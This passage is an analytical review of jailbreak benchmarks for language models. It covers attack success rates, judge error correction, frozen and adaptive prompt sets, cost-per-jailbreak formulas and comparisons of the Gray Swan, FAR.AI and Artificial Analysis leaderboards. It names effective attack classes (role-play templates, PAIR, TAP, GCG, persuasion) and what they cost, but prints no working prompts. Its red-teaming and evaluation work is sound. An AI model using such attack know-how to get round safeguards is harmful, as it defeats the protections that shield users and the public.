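Each seed prompt had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of the 12 screening models, or 17%, but the seed prompts drew them from only 11.08% of the final targets. Selection could explain this fall, since some prompts may have passed the screening by luck, although the change of models could explain it too. The fall doesn't bias the measured increase in unsafe replies under attack, because the researchers tested the plain seed prompts again on the final targets. But they had chosen seed prompts that most models refuse, which left more room for the attacks to raise the rate than a random sample of harmful requests would have.

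MLCommons keeps private the list of which attacks it applied to which seed prompts, but the published percentages give some evidence. Each hazard category has 24 seed prompts and eight targets, so one attack per seed prompt would give 192 replies, and every rate would be a multiple of about 0.52%. The rates for plain requests fit this pattern. For example, the 1.56% rate for violent crime is three replies out of 192. Most of the rates under attack don't fit it, but they are consistent with roughly 2,112 replies per category, which is what eleven attacks on every seed prompt would produce.

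The 18.65% is therefore an average over individual attack prompts, not the share of seed prompts for which at least one attack drew an unsafe reply. The difference matters for the three targets whose unsafe rate was lower under attack than on plain requests. Suppose a target gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests, to 5% of the prompts from nine attacks and to 20% of the prompts from the other two. Its average under attack is 7.7%, which makes it look safer, but someone who used either of the two stronger attacks would succeed twice as often as with plain requests. The real data probably contain some variation of this kind, because role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding attacks and several other kinds stayed below 15%.

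MLCommons bars models that helped create or tune the attacks from being targets. After the test, the researchers found that one attack had used Qwen2.5 7B to write its prompts, and that a compressed copy of the same model was among the eight targets. They kept both the attack and the target model, and calculated the largest effect the overlap could have had on Qwen's score.

Let R be Qwen's unsafe rate over all eleven attacks and x its rate on the attack it had helped to write. Without that attack, the rate would be (11R − x)/10, which is lower than R by (x − R)/10. Since x can't exceed 1, the drop can be at most

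(1 − R)/10.

If R were 0.4, the drop could be at most 0.06, or 6 percentage points. (The benchmark's report gives the formula in percentage points, but the result is a proportion.) Maple and colleagues say a change of this size would not alter Qwen's grade.

The bound covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. Qwen was also one of the three models used to choose the settings for all the attacks, so the whole set may be somewhat more effective against it. The other two models are related to three of the targets: two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of those Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were among the three targets that were safer under attack, so any disadvantage they had from being related was smaller than the effect of whatever made them safer. For the next version, MLCommons plans to check the targets against a list of all models used to build the test before testing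 begins.

According to MLCommons, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any target's replies as unsafe, and the benchmark's overall figure is only 18.65%. The error rates come from 859 human-labelled replies, which were probably harder to judge than average. It is therefore unclear how much the judge's errors distort the benchmark's results.

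### Whether to publish the prompts

JailbreakBench publishes its attack prompts. For each of its 100 seed prompts, it stores the attack prompt, the target's reply, the judge's verdict and the number of queries the search needed, along with the attack's settings. Anyone can replay the attack prompts on a new model or have a different judge score the old replies.

Chao and colleagues argue that publishing the prompts adds little danger, because most attack code is already public and people can find most of the requested information with a search engine. They also expect developers to make models safer by training them on the prompts, although this would make the prompts less useful as a test. GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna at first jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 47% of the seed prompts. After JailbreakBench released its prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models was about 5%, probably because of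 safety updates. Those updates may have been unrelated to the release, because GCG had been public since 2023.

MLCommons publishes its methods and overall results but keeps the attack prompts, the code and even the names of the attacks private. Authorised reviewers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues want to keep developers from training on the prompts and to avoid helping attackers. Because nobody can take back a published prompt, they judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They tested only open-weight models so that they could control who stored the prompts. The seed prompts came from a public set, so only the attacks are secret.

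Secrecy means outsiders have to trust the benchmark's staff. A public list of attacks and seed prompts would have made the arithmetic above unnecessary, and outside researchers could have measured the effect of the Qwen overlap instead of relying on a bound. Controlled access can replace public scrutiny only if independent reviewers use it. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed the attack code.

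Regenerating the prompts regularly can limit the damage from publishing them. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their set without reusing any of its 500 prompts and compared how the two versions ranked ten models. The rankings had a correlation of 0.82, meaning they disagreed on four of the 45 pairs of models. A new edition can therefore largely preserve the ranking while replacing prompts that developers may have seen. But it uses the same attack techniques, so a model that has learned to recognise them may still do unusually well. Scores from two editions also aren't on the same scale, so the tester should run both on the same targets for one release, as when replacing an attacker model.

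Whether to publish the prompts depends on their purpose. Open prompts suit research on attacks and judges, where other teams need to check every step. Private prompts are better for grades that buyers or regulators will rely on, because developers have a strong incentive to train their models for those grades. A tester could also keep the current edition private but publish its hash, then release the prompts once a new edition replaces them. Outsiders could then confirm that the tester had not altered the prompts after the test. For the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons, even old prompts should probably stay private.

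### Combining a frozen set with a fresh search

A tester can get the benefits of both methods by sending the frozen set to every target and also running a new adaptive search on each one, with the same attacker model and limits.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows why reusing fixed prompts is useful. One-shot persuasion succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 (7.63%) than on Fable 5 (0.42%), but Franco had switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests. The rise could therefore come from a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both. The persuasion attack doesn't use the target's replies, so Franco could have sent the 7,826 prompts written for Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 unchanged. A success rate near 0.4% would have pointed to the new attacker as the cause, and one near 7% to the target.

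The adaptive part is most useful when the frozen score falls. Suppose a target's score on the frozen set drops from 30% to 15% between releases, while a fresh search still finds successful jailbreaks for 40% of seed prompts. The developer has probably trained the model to resist the stored prompts or similar ones, which does little to stop an attacker who adapts. If both scores fall, the target has probably become more robust, at least to attackers like the one in the test. If only the adaptive score falls, the tester should check whether the attacker model has started refusing or drifting off topic. The tester should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide these differences.

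To save money, the tester can run the adaptive search on only some of the seed prompts. With 50 seed prompts, PAIR sends at most 4,500 prompts to each target. The tester should pick the 50 at random, because using seed prompts already known to be vulnerable would exaggerate the gap between the two parts. The standard error for a sample this size can be as large as 7 percentage points, so the tester can detect a serious weakness with this part but not a small change.

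Successful prompts from the adaptive search can become candidates for the next frozen set. Any target on which they were found then counts as a construction model, and its score on the new set is no longer comparable with other targets' scores. The tester can keep the comparison fair by leaving out prompts found on that target or its close relatives.

The two parts need different records:

| | Frozen set | Fresh adaptive search |
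|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Finished text in order, with a hash | Every prompt, including failures, and its place in the search |
| How they arose | Attack, attacker model, construction models and settings for each prompt | Attacker model's weights, instructions and sampling settings |
| What the tester kept or stopped | Number of attempts and successes for every candidate, including rejected ones | Limit on prompts, stopping rule, and seed prompts with no usable attack |
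| Target | Exact version, system prompt, chat template and date | The same |
| Judging | Every reply and every judge's verdict | The same, plus the scores that guided the search |

The replies are worth storing because judges improve and sometimes turn out to be wrong. Franco kept the separate verdicts of all five judges, so others can apply a different voting rule without judging anything again. If the replies are kept too, a tester can use a better judge to rescore every past target, including models that their providers have since withdrawn. For an adaptive search, the new scores can correct false successes, but they can't show what the search would have found if it had continued.

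## Comparing results from different labs

A company looking for the model that is hardest to jailbreak can read each developer's report on its own model or use results from an outside programme that tests many developers' models under one protocol. Either way, two scores are comparable only if the testers counted attempts in the same way, had the same kind of access to the models and judged the replies equally well.

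### What developers report about their own models

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research non-profit FAR.AI, developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show progress on the developer's chosen prompts, but not how the model compares with a rival tested on different ones.

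To compare two system cards, a reader needs to know where the prompts came from, who or what wrote them, how many attempts were made per seed prompt, and whether an outsider could rerun the test. If either card omits the number of attempts, the results can't be compared. For example, if one developer reports a 2% attack success rate with one attempt per prompt, and another reports 8% when counting a success if any of 10 attempts works, either model could be the more vulnerable.

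An outsider can't always repeat a developer's test, even when the prompts are published. The developer can test the model without its filters, but an outsider who uses the public service usually can't remove them, so the two could get different scores from the same prompts.

An ASR also gives every successful attack the same weight, whether the reply contains a textbook fact or a working weapon design. Anthropic has proposed a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks and says developers and governments have not agreed on one. It also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5. These submissions can prove that a safeguard fails, but they don't give a success rate because nobody counts the failed attempts.

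Brundage (2026) argues that people outside the leading AI companies cannot reliably check those companies' claims about safety and security. Testing by outside organisations is one remedy.

### Three programmes with one protocol each

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports how often an attempt breaks a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, counts reusable jailbreaks and estimates the cost of finding one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest of the three, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

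| | Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI Security Leaderboard | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Private items, with attacks from public contests | 1,500 combinations of known techniques | Four public tests and one new adversarial test |
| What the score counts | Chance of a break within one attempt | Templates that work on at least 75% of the seed prompts in a subject | Refusals and helpful answers, with more weight on refusals |
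| Models | 54 on its chemical and biological tests | Four at launch | 56 at launch |

### Gray Swan: breaks per attempt

Gray Swan collects attacks by paying people to jailbreak anonymous models in public contests. Its benchmarks use such attacks on each new release, in single messages and longer conversations. Contestants can adapt their attacks to a target's refusals, as PAIR does, but the stored attacks stay the same when used on later models. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

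These are its one-attempt break rates for three models released in November 2026:

| Target | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, but some gaps would take more attempts to confirm than others. On chemical weapons, a tester would need about 140 independent attempts per model for the 95% interval around the difference between Neon and Astra to exclude zero, and about 1,700 for the difference between Sol and Astra. A paired comparison could need fewer.

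In one contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest counts each message as an attempt, so a break at the end of a 20-message conversation counts as one success in 20. A model that takes longer conversations to break therefore gets a lower rate, even if every conversation eventually succeeds. The participants may also have divided their time and skill unevenly among the models. The contest shows what a large crowd of adaptive attackers achieved, but its rates shouldn't be compared directly with the benchmark's.

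### FAR.AI: counting reusable jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a test that uses only fixed attacks. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known prompts. Each template has a core strategy that carries the request. It may also have supporting techniques such as a persona, at most one encoding or media conversion, and a scripted follow-up message.

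The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. They then tested each template on each target in three stages:

1. Try the template on eight seed prompts in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Keep it for any subject in which at least four succeed.
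2. Try it on 24 new seed prompts in those subjects, and keep it where at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 seed prompts in the subject. It counts as a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

Testing 1,500 templates on 360 seed prompts and four targets would require over two million prompts without the early stages. The first stage needs 240,000 prompts and loses few good templates. A template that works on 75% of seed prompts has about a 97% chance of passing this stage.

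| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The scores depended heavily on the choice of templates. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random templates were universal in at least one subject, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The four models nevertheless fell into the same two groups with both sets. Two labs could therefore build different sets from the same techniques, report incompatible percentages and still agree on which models are weak.

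FAR.AI's rule for counting successes suits an attacker who wants one method that works on nearly every request. A template that works on 70% of requests does not count, nor does a prompt that an attacker model writes for one request. FAR.AI counted no successes against Fable 5, while Franco found that about 5% of TAP searches succeeded against the same model. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's attacks were fixed and each had to work on most requests in a subject, whereas TAP could write a new prompt for every request.

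All the targets ran through their developers' public interfaces, so the test covered any filters as well as the models' own refusals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a high level throughout. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, so this should, if anything, have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models, look slightly weaker.

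The public version of the report leaves out the details needed to repeat the attacks. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the full version, so some outsiders could attempt a rerun. Timm and colleagues also gave it to the companies before publication to help them improve their safeguards. That is a good way to get weaknesses fixed, but it would make a later drop in attack success on the same 1,500 templates weaker evidence of general progress.

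### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing their spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, so they are a better measure of relative difficulty than of what a newcomer would spend.

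The $58 in FAR.AI's announcement was the average cost of developing a template that was universal in at least one subject. The announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, but the technical report contradicts this, because no template was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of a search that stops at the first. The attacker tries templates in random order, screens each on eight prompts and confirms the survivors on 103. The expected cost is

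price per prompt × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × templates tried,

where s is the average chance that a template passes the screen. The number of templates tried is higher when the successful ones are close variants of each other, because these amount to fewer separate weaknesses.

| Target | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
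| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Grok's weakest subject depends on how cost is measured. By average spending, it is cyber, at $24 per jailbreak according to the announcement. But by the cost of a search for the first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. Reports that give a dollar figure therefore need to include the formula used to calculate it.

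The $14,200 is a lower bound on cost for cases in which the search found nothing, including every subject on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It may be much too high. If a target refuses nearly everything, few templates pass the screen, so an attacker who screens should need about eight prompts per template instead of 103. Under the published formula, the bound for that attacker should be about a thirteenth of the bound for one who doesn't screen, but Timm and colleagues report $14,200 for both. If that figure is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the attacker who does would be about $1,100. That is 11 times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in chemistry, whereas FAR.AI announced a hundredfold gap. The zero counts don't depend on this calculation and are stronger evidence of a difference than the dollar figures.

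### Artificial Analysis: refusals and helpfulness together

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test. The Safety Index avoids this by sending both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the answer rate on the harmless ones. Artificial Analysis limits the first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns.

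A combined score can't be turned back into an ASR. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. So would a model that refused 98% and answered 74%, although the first complied with harmful requests five times as often. The index suits a buyer who needs a useful product as well as a safe one. For jailbreak resistance alone, the index's adversarial component is more relevant, because the overall score also includes ordinary requests.

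Differences in access conditions make comparisons between open and closed models harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This is realistic for an attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters out. But if a closed model scores better, the cause could be its training or its filters. A business that adds a filter to an open model may also get a better result than the model's score in the index.

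### Whether the rankings agree

The leaderboards agree most at the top and bottom of their rankings. F5 (2026), a security company that publishes a monthly ranking, placed Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 and more on Grok 4.5 than on any other model. Gray Swan's November results cover later models, but OpenAI's models ranked ahead of Google's, as they did in FAR.AI's July results. This is only weak evidence that the leaderboards agree, because versions from the same developer can differ greatly.

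Labs are less likely to agree on models in the middle of a ranking, where changing the protocol can shift scores by more than the gap between two models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The models ranked differently on the two tests. Cisco, which carried out the study, reports ASRs from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Two labs can therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

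The subjects a test covers can also change the ranking. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. A programme that covers only biological weapons could therefore give a model a much better score than one that covers general crime. The institute had found jailbreaks for every system it tested, which is another reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros as proof of safety.

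The programmes aren't fully independent, either. Gray Swan, NVIDIA and Microsoft were among the partners that supported the risk taxonomy launched with the Safety Index, and NVIDIA and Microsoft also develop models. Agreement between the programmes' results is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected, though these ties don't show that the scores are biased.

### How a judge can separate equal targets

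Two labs can send the same prompts to the same model and still get different scores if their judges make different errors. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models within one lab, because a single judge may classify one model's replies more accurately than another's.

In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, J is the judge's verdict, *s* the ideal ruling and α = Pr(s = 1) the true success probability. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it records, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly records as successes:

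TPR = Pr(J = 1 | s = 1) and FPR = Pr(J = 1 | s = 0).

A recorded success is either a real one that the judge caught or a failure that it misread. With one reply per seed prompt, the expected ASR is the sum of these two probabilities:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Two targets, A and B, could both fail on exactly half of the attacks, but B often replies with long, safe advice that the judge misclassifies as help with the harmful request.

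| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 50% | 80% | 12% | 46% |
| Target B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. More seed prompts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

If the judge's error rates were the same for both targets, the expected measured gap would be (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B). An imperfect judge would then understate the real gap but keep the targets in the right order, as long as it was better than chance. A reliable comparison therefore requires both the same judge and similar error rates on each target.

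A tester can estimate those rates by having people label a sample of each target's replies, and then correct the score:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For target B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction works badly when TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in either then have a large effect on the corrected rate.

FAR.AI did label replies separately for each target model. Its automated judge caught 75.3% of the jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. On Grok 4.3, the version before the one on the leaderboard, it caught 77.0%, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. If both models really failed half the time, the judge would be expected to report a 40% failure rate for each, so there is no sign that it favours either model.

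The check is less informative about the strongest models. FAR.AI labelled 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Human reviewers at first counted five GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but none still counted after a second, blind review. With no confirmed jailbreaks on either model, the check cannot measure how often the judge would miss one. The judge's other errors are too rare to explain the large gap between the two groups.

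The same formula shows how strict FAR.AI's 75% threshold is. Overall, the judge caught 76.4% of real jailbreaks and had a false positive rate of 2.3%, so a measured ASR of 75% requires a true rate of about 98%. In biology, the judge caught only 66.7%, so even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 67%. That may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any model. It can't be the full explanation, because the maximum expected score for explosives is also below the threshold, at 73%, and the search did find some there. The judge probably misses fewer jailbreaks when an attack is strong enough to get clear, detailed answers.

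### The same attack under three judges

In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, changing the judge reversed the ranking of the target models. They ran PAIR on 50 requests against three open models and scored the results in three ways.

| How the replies were judged | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
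| Language model with a written standard | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 was the easiest target to jailbreak according to the classifier and the hardest according to the language model. The procedures also differed in how they picked one reply from several, so not all of the difference comes from the verdicts. But a reader who saw only one row would not know that another lab might reach the opposite conclusion.

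The ranking of attacks also changed with the judge. Translation into less common languages ranked first of the eight attacks under the refusal-phrase rule, at 96.0%, and last under the language-model judge, at 2.7%. But looser judges don't always give higher scores. The classifier recorded no successes for the DeepInception template on any target, while the language-model judge recorded 37.3%.

Two users of the same tool can get different results if they score replies with different judges. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored every reply twice, once with garak's default detectors, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement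 ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

The disagreement rate between two judges is the most that the ASR can change when one replaces the other. If they disagree on 20% of replies, but each alone records a success on half of those, the ASR doesn't change. A category just over the 5% disagreement threshold may therefore be stable enough for many purposes. The six categories with disagreement above 50% are much more worrying.

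The judges may also disagree partly because they define success differently. garak's detectors are tailored to particular attacks, while Grok 4.1 used one general set of instructions for all of them. To find out which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the unstable categories. Against GPT-5.2's verdicts, the original detectors were 72% accurate and the researchers' own approach was 89% accurate. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported ASR by up to 33 points in either direction. The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right, since the reference verdicts came mainly from that model, but the finding that two judges often disagree does not depend on it.

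A lab that reports a garak score should name the detector as well as the attack category and the version of the tool. If it also shares the stored replies, another lab can find out how much of a difference between their results comes from how the replies were judged.

### Scores copied from other papers

Researchers often compare a new attack with older ones by copying the older scores from the original papers. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for REPRO, so they don't present their results as a ranking.

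The persuasion attack PAP, which they cite, shows how much this can matter. They report an ASR of over 92% on Llama 2 7B Chat and two GPT models. When Nguyen and colleagues ran PAP on a 7B version of Llama 2, it succeeded on 22% of requests under their language-model judge and 26% under the refusal-phrase rule. The original attack drew on 40 persuasion techniques, while Nguyen and colleagues used five. The number of attempts, the attacker model and the target's settings can all add to such a gap.

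If someone copied the 92% into Nguyen and colleagues' table of results for Llama 2, PAP would appear to beat DeepInception, at 30%, by 62 points. In the actual test, PAP scored eight points lower than DeepInception. That difference could be due to chance on 50 requests, but the 62-point lead would exist only because the table mixed two protocols.

When rerunning an old attack costs too much, its original score can still go in a separate list, along with the judge, number of attempts and target version used. The score shows that the attack worked under those conditions, but not whether it is better than other attacks.

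### The evidence each claim needs

A single confirmed break is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. A claim about one attack needs a stated method and budget. A general claim that one model is safer than another needs results from several kinds of attack, because a model can resist familiar templates and still fail against an attacker who adapts. Every comparison should also use the same seed prompts, counting rule and access conditions, and a judge whose errors the tester has checked on each target.

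| Claim | Fixed templates | Frozen prompt set | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A's safeguards can fail" | One success that a person has confirmed | The same | The same |
| "A refuses these prompts more often than B" | Identical finished prompts and a paired comparison | The same, with no target among the construction models | Not suitable, since A and B receive different prompts |
| "A resists this attack at this budget" | Named templates and a fixed number of attempts per seed prompt | The replay rate, which covers only the stored prompts | A named attacker model, a query limit and repeated searches |
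| "A costs more to break than B" | Total spending on the search for a working template, including failures | The cost of creating the set as well as replaying it | Spending on the attacker, target and judge, including failed searches |
| "A is harder to break than its predecessor" | The same private templates on both versions | The same private set on both versions | The same pinned attacker on both versions, to rule out attacker drift |
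| "A is safer than B" | A lower ASR on private templates from many classes, plus adaptive tests | A lower ASR on a set built with several unrelated models, plus adaptive tests | A lower ASR with several strong attackers at equal budgets, plus tests of other attack classes |
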